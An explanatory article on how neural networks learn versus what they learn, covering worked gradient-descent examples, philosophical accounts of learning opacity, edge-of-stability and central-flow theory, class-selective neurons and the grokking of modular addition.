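# Explaining how a machine-learning model learns and what it has learned

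## What is the difference between how a model learns and what it learns?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what the function computes, such as which word a language model puts next or whether an image classifier answers "cat" or "dog". People write a fairly short program, the training procedure, to set the weights rather than choosing them themselves. The program starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them in response to examples until the network does its task well. The resulting model works, but its makers often cannot say why it gives the answers it does.

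Most work on explaining machine-learning models, including explainable AI and interpretability, is about the finished model. A smaller body of work is about training itself, including why an ability appears when it does and why two runs of the same program produce different models. Answers to these two kinds of question are easy to confuse, and knowing how training works makes them easier to tell apart.

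### From one step to a training run

The smallest possible network has a single weight that multiplies its input. Suppose the only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is too low. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (6 − 2)² = 16.

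Next the procedure computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. In this case it is −2 × 2 × (6 − 2) = −16. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss. The update rule moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a small number the programmer picks, the learning rate:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. This is gradient descent, and nearly all neural networks learn by some version of it.

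A training run consists of many such steps, each changing many weights at once. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a complete run into 200 lines of plain Python. The script trains a tiny language model on a list of 32,000 first names. At each step it takes one name, has the model assign probabilities to each next letter, computes the loss from the probability given to the correct letter, works out a gradient for every weight and updates them all. The update rule is Adam, a refinement of the rule above that keeps running averages of past gradients. The model has 4,192 weights and the run lasts 1,000 steps. The loss starts near 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 symbols, and ends around 2.37. This means the typical probability of the right letter rises from under 4% to about 9%, which is enough for the model to generate new names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

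Before the first step, the script randomly shuffles the list of names and draws random starting weights. A random seed is a number that fixes all such choices, so the same seed gives the same run. The run's 1,000 steps use only 1,000 of the 32,000 names, so a different seed changes most of the examples as well as the starting weights.

Developers train large language models in several runs, each starting from the weights that the previous run produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual order. Pretraining comes first and uses a massive, varied body of text. Post-training then uses a much smaller and usually narrower dataset to shape the model for its purpose. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between the two, which mixes more specialised material, such as code and mathematics, into general text. Post-training often has several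 parts. For OLMo 2 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better; and reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers that a program can check.

Developers save copies of the weights during training. These copies, called checkpoints, are working models that anyone who has them can test. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to procedures. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.09 at step 9,000 of pretraining, 4.74 at step 93,000, 7.10 at step 187,000, and only 8.39 at step 557,000. The smaller OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, scored 1.59 after 1.9 million steps of pretraining, then 6.39 after the much shorter midtraining phase. These scores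 are all low compared with the 43.16 that Olmo 3 32B, a newer and larger model, scores after post-training. Testing a series of checkpoints shows when performance changed, but not what changed in the weights or what in the data caused it.

Outsiders can rarely investigate such questions because many developers release only the final weights, or no weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues for releasing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data. Even a complete record does not guarantee understanding, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which part of machine learning is the hard one to understand.

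### A short recipe and an unreadable result

One well-known answer is that how a model learns is easier to explain than what it learns. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and can write their own. The trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and rerun any computation, but Lillicrap and Kording say they know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

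Their explanation for the gap is based on compression. They argue that understanding something, at least as far as humans have managed so far, means having a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into books of principles, without much success, because any short list of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity. A network that recognises everyday objects faces the same problem, since most of what there is to know about, say, balloons (rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns) does not follow from any general principle. The network has to learn it from data and store it in its weights. The evidence available in 2019 supported this view. Researchers could not readily shrink networks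 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people still could not interpret the smaller versions.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone who has a network's finished weights, but no idea how it learned, can use them for the task the network already does and for little else. With the architecture, the loss and the update rule, that person could build variants for new tasks. For this reason, Lillicrap and Kording wanted neuroscientists to study how brains learn before trying to decode what brains have learned.

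The argument is stronger against the hope of a complete and compact account of a capable model than against partial accounts. Lillicrap and Kording concede that a rough description of one function, such as the control of eye movements, might be useful, and that a full understanding of an ImageNet network may one day be possible. Incompressibility is also only one of the proposed explanations for opacity. Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) lists several causes, including that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of these models. That lack might be temporary.

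The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reach a similar conclusion using an example from mathematics. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours suffice for any flat map, by checking 1,834 graphs. The proof was too long for a human to survey, but Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which graph the program was checking and by what method. With a hypothetical neural network that sorts graphs into four-colourable and not, and has never made a mistake in testing, an observer could still say which graph it is processing, but not how it decides. Duede and Davey think the trained network is what is opaque. They find "nothing mysterious or opaque" about the training procedure, since its rules are intelligible and anyone can see how the code carries them out.

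### Why training can be opaque as well

Other philosophers think this understates how hard training is to understand. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity, the familiar kind, is a lack of understanding of what the finished model computes and why it gives a particular output. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the weights, and the behaviour that depends on them, change during training. Stein and Raidl build on earlier distinctions by Søgaard and Boge. Søgaard called a network training-opaque if experts cannot say, upon inspection, how its training data led to its weights. Boge described two dimensions of the problem, how a network changes in response to data and what it has learned.

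The designers of a network have the code, the data and the settings. In Stein and Raidl's view, they therefore have a perfectly accurate representation of the learning process, which climate scientists lack for the climate, but they may still not understand it. Stein and Raidl propose a practical test for one of several senses of understanding. A researcher understands a process if she can anticipate the broad consequences of her assumptions without doing the full calculation, and can steer the process accordingly. By this test, researchers understand the training of large networks poorly. For example, practitioners have few principled guidelines for choosing the distribution of the starting weights, so they mostly guess and then adjust by trial and error.

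The one-weight network shows what passing the test would look like. A little algebra shows that each step of its run multiplies the distance between the weight and its ideal value, 3, by (1 − 8 × learning rate). With a learning rate of 0.05, the factor is 0.6, so the distance shrinks by 40% at every step. With a learning rate of 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, and the loss climbs from 16 to 31 to 61. We can tell from the formula, before the first step, that any learning rate above 0.25 will move the weight farther from 3 at every step.

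No such formula is available for Karpathy's 4,192 weights, let alone for billions. The update rule is similar, but the gradient for each weight now depends on the current values of the others, which are all changing too. A reader can understand each of the 200 lines of code and still be unable to tell, without running them, that the model will produce "vialan".

Both camps can be right because they make different comparisons. Lillicrap and Kording compare the recipe with the finished weights, and the recipe is plainly easier to understand. Stein and Raidl compare the recipe with the training run that follows from it, and someone can know the update rule without knowing what it will produce. The two camps still disagree somewhat about how useful it is to know the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording say it supports useful "interventions and predictions", and they have a point when an engineer applies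 a working method to a new task. It helps less when the engineer wants to know in advance what a changed setting will do. Stein and Raidl suspect that part of the difficulty is irreducible because it stems from the complexity of the learning process itself.

Understanding how a model learns does not guarantee understanding what it has learned, or the reverse. A full log of the training run may show when each ability appeared without explaining why the finished model gives a particular answer. Someone who has only the final weights can study the model's computations for years and still not know the order in which it acquired its abilities. Stein and Raidl do expect that understanding the learning process would most likely help explain the finished model too, since that process produces the model. This is plausible, but how far it holds is an empirical question.

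### Six questions about one model

An explanation can therefore be about the process or the product, and it can be given before, during or after training. Together, these distinctions give six kinds of question. The table has an example of each, all about OLMo 2 7B and its how-to instructions. The scores are the ones above, but the worries about warnings, stock phrases and tyres are made up for illustration.

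| | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** (how weights and abilities change) | With this data and these settings, will the how-to score keep rising or stall? | Gains have slowed since step 187,000. Is something wrong, and would a different learning rate help? | What took the score from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 4.74 at step 93,000, and which training texts contributed? |
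| **Product** (what the model computes) | Can the designers guarantee that the finished model will never leave out a safety warning? | Does the model at step 93,000 keep track of the order of steps, or does it string together stock phrases? | Why does the finished model tell a user to jack up the car before loosening the wheel nuts? |

A proactive account is given before training. It may predict the outcome of training, or it may be a design that fixes part of that outcome in advance. A real-time explanation is given during training; "real time" does not refer to use. An explanation that a chatbot gives as it answers a customer belongs in the right-hand column, because the chatbot's training is over. Explanations in the middle column are special because the team can still act on them by changing the data, lowering the learning rate or stopping the run.

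Everything in the right-hand column is a post-hoc explanation, including some work that seems to belong in the middle column. A researcher who opens the step 93,000 checkpoint a year later is studying an intermediate state of the model, but her findings can't change the finished run. The tests in *How2Everything* that produced the scores were of this kind.

### What an explanation has to do

Plausible explanations are easy to invent for any of the six cells, so some standards are necessary. One is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Suppose someone proposes that the imaginary network that sorts graphs tries out colourings one after another. That explanation fits every answer the network has given, since the answers are all correct, but it could still be entirely false about the computation inside. Agreement with the outputs is therefore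 weak evidence of faithfulness. The same standard applies to explanations of the learning process, so an explanation of why the how-to score rose has to match what actually changed the weights during the run.

An explanation should also support what-if questions. If the wheel-nut blunder came from a particular phrase in the user's request, rewording the phrase should remove it. If it came from a batch of bad car manuals in the training data, training without them should produce a different result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which considers whether astrophysicists should worry about using opaque methods, argues that explanations and counterfactuals are hard to extract from an opaque model, and that this limits both trust in the model and what scientists can learn from it. What-if questions about the product are usually easy to test, because one can run the model again with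 a different input. Testing one about the process may require another training run.

An explanation has to suit the person who receives it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank's customer doesn't know why the system rejected their credit card application but the bank could find out. In the standard case, the experts don't know either. In deep opacity, they couldn't find out even with their best efforts. Müller also points out that a rejected customer who asks why wants a justification as well as a causal explanation, meaning some reason to think that the decision rested on acceptable grounds.

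These standards can conflict. A printout of all 7 billion weights would be a perfectly faithful description of OLMo 2 7B, and in principle anyone could use it to answer any what-if question about the model's outputs by redoing the arithmetic. But it would be useless to the person with the flat tyre and of very little use to the engineers.

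## Why is training hard to explain when every step can be recorded?

Suppose the developers of OLMo 2 7B had saved all 7 billion weights after each of the first 557,000 training steps. At two bytes per weight, the record would fill nearly 8 petabytes. Anyone with the record could look up any weight at any of those steps, but would still have to work out why the how-to score rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

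Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to complexity rather than a lack of access. They mean complexity in the natural scientist's sense, where many interacting parts produce organised behaviour without central control. An open training run can be inspected, but it is too complex to follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives an example of a model made opaque by secrecy instead: COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that the model is not too complex to follow.

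Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how a state changes over time. The state consists of all the weights, the update rule determines how they change, and the training data act as the system's environment. They argue that three properties of this system limit understanding: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback between the weights, and sensitivity to the data.

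In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also start from the fact that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and they too think complexity is the obstacle. They expect a mathematical theory of training to overcome it, whereas Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity will remain.

### Sensitivity to the starting weights

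In some systems, a small change at the start grows into a large change later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model population sizes:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is the growth rate. With r = 4, starting at 0.51 gives 0.53049 after ten steps, and starting at 0.52 gives 0.99577. After one step the two values are 0.9996 and 0.9984, closer together than at the start, but after five steps they are 0.099 and 0.357.

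This is a serious problem for atmospheric scientists because they can never measure the atmosphere's starting state exactly. Their forecasts drift, and a bad forecast may be due to a wrong model or a tiny measurement error. Machine-learning researchers do not have this problem because they have the exact starting weights and the code. But Stein and Raidl judge understanding by the ability to anticipate what a choice will lead to, and they think this ability still suffers.

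Their evidence comes from two older sets of experiments. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio drew starting weights from uniform distributions that differed only in their parameters. For one type of network, the choice changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015, He and colleagues compared two bell-shaped distributions that differed in one parameter, and on one task a network learned with one but not the other. Saturation partly explains these results. A neuron saturates when its input is so extreme that changing it barely affects the output, so the weights that feed the neuron get tiny gradients and hardly move.

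As a remedy, both papers proposed using a short calculation to choose the spread of the starting weights so that signals neither fade nor blow up as they pass through the layers. Standard software now includes these remedies. Researchers therefore have a principled guideline for this setting, though they still choose many others by trial and error.

The experiments also do not show chaos. A system is chaotic when tiny changes in its state grow rapidly while the rules and settings stay the same. A different initialisation strategy rescales all the starting weights at once. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that their reading depends on what counts as a small change, and they think changing one parameter of the distribution qualifies. But a system can respond sharply to a changed setting without being chaotic. The one-weight network converges with a learning rate of 0.24 and diverges with 0.26, yet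 two runs that start close together at 0.24 only get closer. Saturation is also unlike chaos, since weights that barely move cannot drift far apart.

A direct test for chaos would change one starting weight by a millionth, keep everything else the same, and measure how the gap between the two runs grows.

### Feedback between the weights

Stein and Raidl's second property is feedback. Their example from nature is predators and prey. The number of prey affects how often each predator makes a kill, and the kills in turn change the number of prey.

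Weights affect one another in a similar way through the gradient. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights, a and b. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 2, the squared error is (ab − 2)². The gradient for a is 2b(ab − 2), which depends on b. When both weights are 1, the gradient for a is −2. If b is 0.1 instead, the gradient for a is −0.38, so a moves about a fifth as far. Each step changes both weights, and therefore both gradients.

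In the natural sciences, feedback of this kind often leaves researchers without a formula for how the parts of a system will evolve, so they turn to computer simulations, which can themselves be hard to understand. Machine-learning researchers can run the real process instead of a simulation, but without a usable formula they have to experiment and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl think this is how feedback contributes to learning opacity. They cite a 2024 critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that experimenters often favour the result they hope for, concentrate on performance, leave key concepts vague and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some findings have failed to replicate.

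Those problems are real, but they come mostly from research practice, and better experiments would reduce them. Stein and Raidl also concede that feedback among the parts does not rule out a formula for the whole. For example, ecologists can use equations for the sizes of predator and prey populations without following individual animals.

### Sensitivity to the data

A network can learn only if training depends on the data, but the effects of the data are hard to foresee. They depend on the order of the examples as well as their content. In a 2009 experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switching to more varied shapes. How well the network handled new images depended on when they made the switch.

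Stein and Raidl cite Koh and Liang (2017), who altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. The change flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl infer that nobody can tell by looking at the data whether two training runs will go differently.

Koh and Liang calculated which pixels to alter using influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example will affect the model's outputs. They also retrained only the last layer of the network, which is far simpler than training all of it. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting the effect of training data by looking at it, and that in this simple setting a calculation can do much better.

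Sensitivity to context can also limit how many cases an explanation covers, which makes the explanation less valuable. In fields such as biology, generalisations often hold only under certain conditions. Some ants, for example, forage all day in mild weather but take a midday break when it is hot, so an account of their behaviour in mild weather will not cover hot days. Explanations of training might be similarly limited. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has checked whether an explanation of a training phenomenon still holds when the data or their order change, and they leave the question open.

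### The edge of stability

Despite this complexity, theory has explained one puzzle about training, which is why a run can succeed even with an oscillation that, according to the textbook account, should make it fail.

Consider a single weight w with a bowl-shaped loss, ½Sw², whose lowest point is at w = 0. S is the curvature, so a larger S means a steeper bowl. The gradient is Sw, and one step with learning rate (or step size) η turns w into (1 − ηS)w. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 1, a small difference in curvature decides the outcome:

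| Step | Curvature S = 19 (factor −0.9) | Curvature S = 21 (factor −1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.729 | −1.331 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 2.594 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117.4 |

In both cases the weight jumps across the bowl at every step. With S = 19 it lands a little closer to the bottom each time, and with S = 21 a little farther away. The boundary is S = 20, or 2/η in general.

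In a network with many weights, the curvature varies by direction. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Researchers naturally assumed that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. The sharpness rose until it crossed 2/η and the weights began to oscillate, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around 2/η, while the loss jumped up and down but fell over the long run. When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through, which raises the threshold, the sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only at the new threshold.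 This was good evidence that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down.

We cannot explain this with the simple bowl, because its curvature never changes. In the network with weights a and b, it does. Any pair with ab = 2 gives a perfect answer, but the sharpness at such a point is 2(a² + b²), which is 32.5 at a = 4 and b = 0.5 and only 8 where the two weights are equal. Suppose we start at a = 4 and b = 0.51, with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is only 0.0016, but the sharpness is well above the threshold of 20. The weights overshoot by more and more, and after seven steps the loss is 36.6. Then they land in a flatter area and settle near a = 1.25 and b = 1.60, where the sharpness is about 8 and the answer is again correct.

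Larger networks tend to make many smaller corrections instead of one big jump. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism, which Damian and others had worked out in 2023. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x along the steepest direction. The gradient then includes an extra term, ½x²∇S, where ∇S points in the direction that raises the sharpness S fastest. Each step goes against the gradient, so this term reduces the sharpness, and wider swings reduce it more. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. Nobody has yet explained why it tends to rise in the first place.

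### Central flows

The exact path is not predictable just because the mechanism is known. Cohen and colleagues describe the path as highly sensitive to its starting point even when only one direction oscillates. When several directions oscillate, the oscillations interact and the behaviour is often chaotic. This is much better evidence of sensitive dependence than the experiments with initialisation strategies are.

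Their solution was to stop trying to predict every swing and to look for the path that the weights follow on average. They call the equation for this path a central flow. With one oscillating direction, it is:

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here w stands for all the weights together, and ∇L is the ordinary gradient of the loss. The second term is the average effect of the oscillation, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues find σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η. Only one value satisfies this:

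σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary descent would increase the sharpness. The swings must be just large enough, on average, to cancel that increase. When the sharpness is below the threshold, the central flow reduces to the gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent.

The equation's sharpness stays at 2/η because the threshold is built into it, so this is not evidence that the equation is correct. The tests are whether it correctly predicts the path through the weights, the size of the swings and the average loss. Cohen and colleagues ran training and the central flow side by side on six kinds of network: a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer for images, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model for sequences. In general, the flow stayed much closer to the actual weights than the gradient flow did, and it matched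 the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. For the vision transformer, this remained true after a second direction began to oscillate around step 3,600.

The networks and tasks were small. The image models learned from 1,000 pictures in four classes, and the sequence models learned to sort eight numbers. The match got worse with large learning rates, large spikes and networks with components whose slope changes abruptly, such as the popular ReLU function. It was also often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. The derivation is informal, although Berthier's *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in one regime.

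Within these limits, central flows explain why a run can make steady progress while its loss jumps around. The measured loss is roughly the loss on the central path plus a contribution from the swings, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss on the central path never rises. Researchers can also use central flows to test what would happen if an optimiser behaved differently. For RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, they switched off the part of the flow that steers away from high curvature. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. Steering away from sharp regions therefore helps RMSProp train faster, which is hard to see from its update rule.

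Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to optimisers with momentum, including Adam and its variant AdamW. They tested three image networks with between about 30,000 and 157,000 weights, using 5,000 images. With Adam, their smooth models stayed about six times closer to the actual path than the usual approximation on one network, and 20 to 30 times closer on the other two. The models became less accurate as more directions became unstable. In a long run with plain gradient descent, the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and doubled again when a third did, though both models were still far more accurate than the usual approximation.

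All of these results are for full-batch training. Large language models train on small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any single smooth path runs through the middle of such a run. Computing a central flow also takes more computation than the training it describes. It can't replace the run, but an engineer can use it to predict some things, such as that a lower learning rate will allow a higher sharpness. Stein and Raidl's test of understanding requires this sort of prediction.

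### Choosing what to leave out

Averaging always discards some detail, but researchers can choose how much. Regis and Chewi distinguish three time scales at the edge of stability. The weights jump back and forth at every step, the size of the jumps rises and falls over a longer period, and the centre of the oscillation drifts more slowly still. A central flow keeps only the slow drift and the average size and direction of the jumps. In *Rod Flow* (2026), Regis and Chewi introduce a rival model that averages out only the back-and-forth jumps and still follows the rise and fall in their size.

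The two models agree closely when rod flow is averaged over many steps. In a test with two unstable directions, Regis and Chewi compared the models' descriptions of the oscillation on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different. The score was 0.69 for a single step of rod flow and 0.06 when they averaged rod flow over 250 steps. Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) offers another model that keeps the rise and fall, and it also matches gradient descent on a convolutional network. Explaining why the sharpness overshoots its threshold requires one of these finer models, but a central flow is often enough to describe the long-term path.

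None of them would explain OLMo's how-to score, because they describe the loss and its curvature but not what the network has learned. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, described the learned content more coarsely. They reduced the activity in a middle layer at many checkpoints to the ten patterns that varied most. On image, income and television-news data, using only these ten patterns changed accuracy by at most five percentage points. They then measured how combinations of the patterns affected the output. By their count there are 2,048 possible combinations, but in several examples fewer than 60 closely approximated the output. Some combinations lasted throughout training, while others appeared early and then vanished or reversed their effect.

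This is a big simplification, but not yet a full explanation. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations mix several meanings, so a person cannot simply name what each one stands for. The method also needs checkpoints that have already been saved, so it summarises a run without predicting it.

### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl argue that some sources of opacity may be irreducible because their three properties are fundamental to how neural networks learn, and removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They suspect that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable algorithms from the start "might be a pipe dream".

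The first part of this is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because a permanent property can still be understood. Central flows, for example, explain the long-term effect of the oscillations without removing them. Stein and Raidl partly allow for this, since they suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining, meaning how much detail to average away, may be promising. Simon and colleagues, who include Jeremy Cohen, put most of their hopes in that approach. They want a theory of aggregate quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without tracking every particle.

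Even the logistic map is predictable at a coarser level. With r = 4, knowing the starting value to three decimal places doesn't help predict x a hundred steps later. But for almost every starting value, in the long run x averages 0.5 and spends one third of its time below 0.25.

Averages are less useful when a tiny difference determines a lasting outcome. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof, where a slight displacement decides which side it rolls down. With a coarse theory, we might predict that half of such balls will go left, but we couldn't explain why a particular ball did, because the theory leaves out the slight displacement.

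Training seems to involve both situations. At the edge of stability, on small networks, the details of the oscillations mostly have little lasting effect. Other small differences may matter more, since runs with different seeds can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside. For these, a theory of averages could at best give the odds of each outcome. Explaining why a particular run went one way would require the record of that run and probably a second run with something changed.

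## What does replaying a training run show that the finished model does not?

A researcher replays a training run by going through its saved checkpoints in order. She can give each one the same test, as *How2Everything* did with how-to procedures, or measure something inside it, such as how strongly a neuron responds to pictures of dogs. She can also restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed and compare the new run with the original. Outsiders can do this with a few families of language models, including Pythia, OLMo and MultiBERTs, because their developers have released checkpoints from throughout training.

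Replaying a training run can correct mistakes about the finished model, even though it is done after the fact, because two structures that look equally important in the final weights may have developed very differently during training.

### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares the study of finished models with natural history before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality, but the way cuckoos evolved suggests that the bird is being tricked. A structure in a neural network may also not be what it seems. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and no longer serve the purpose it once did, or it may be a side effect that never did anything.

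The usual way to check whether a part matters is ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing whether the model gets worse. Saphra points out that this puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurred during training, so it may fail for that reason alone. Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because if several neurons do the same job, removing one of them changes little.

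Neurons that respond mainly to one class of image are a good example. They once looked like a promising route to interpretability, because a neuron that responds only to goldfish seems to come with its own explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. They measured selectivity by comparing a neuron's average response to its top class with its average response to all the others:

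selectivity = (top class − others) / (top class + others)

A neuron with average responses of 6 and 2 scores 0.5. One that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos added this score to the loss so that training would raise or lower selectivity. Raising it made every network worse. Reducing it improved the test accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by more than 2%. In another, ResNet20, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%.

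To find out why networks learn selective neurons at all, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied training runs of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. Each run lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, fell quickly over the next few and then settled. They then penalised selectivity in those layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered accuracy for the rest of the run, but the same penalty had almost no effect if it started after the first epoch. The selective neurons had helped the network start learning, and those that remained were mostly no longer needed.

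Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this story to argue that a science of AI has to study training. They say that researchers found that selective neurons damage performance, and that Ranadive and colleagues then explained why. The evidence is somewhat more mixed. Selectivity was harmful in one network but merely unnecessary in another. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, selective neurons stayed important throughout training, as expected of layers that have to produce a class. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered from the early damage over 20 or more epochs. Nobody yet knows how early selectivity helps, though Ranadive and colleagues suspect that it gives all the layers a crude shortcut while the network still behaves almost like a linear function.

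The finished network was enough to establish that most of these neurons were dispensable. Only the replay could explain what they were doing there.

### Grokking

A replay is most informative when the researcher already knows exactly what the finished model computes, because she can then look for parts of that computation in earlier checkpoints. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to do addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 60 + 70 is 17. The network had one layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Every step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch. The optimiser applied strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

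The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. The usual curves did not change for thousands of epochs. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had discovered this kind of delayed success in 2022 and named it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights. We can picture it as a dial with 113 marks. The network represents a number a by the position of a hand that has moved a steps, with k marks to a step. It stores this position as the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b, and then combines the two positions with identities from school trigonometry:

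cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the position of the hand after a + b steps. A full turn brings the hand back to where it was, so the network needs no separate step to handle the wrap-around at 113. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

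With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network avoids this by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. For k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding all five cosines with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

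The evidence that this explanation is faithful is strong, because the researchers changed the computation as well as observing it. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing them with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting the five key frequencies from the output made the network worse than guessing, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

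Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each earlier point in the run. They defined two quantities:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies from the output. If it is low, the trigonometric algorithm already works, even if other parts of the network are drowning it out.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm, which means that it has memorised them.

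These two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

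During the 8,000 epochs in which the training and test curves were flat, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network removed the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay seems to cause the change, because the algorithm fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularisation. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

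Varma and colleagues (2023) developed the idea of two competing solutions into a theory, and used it to predict that a network that has grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a much smaller dataset. Their experiments confirmed this. Because nobody had reported the effect before, the result supports the theory better than another good fit to an old run would.

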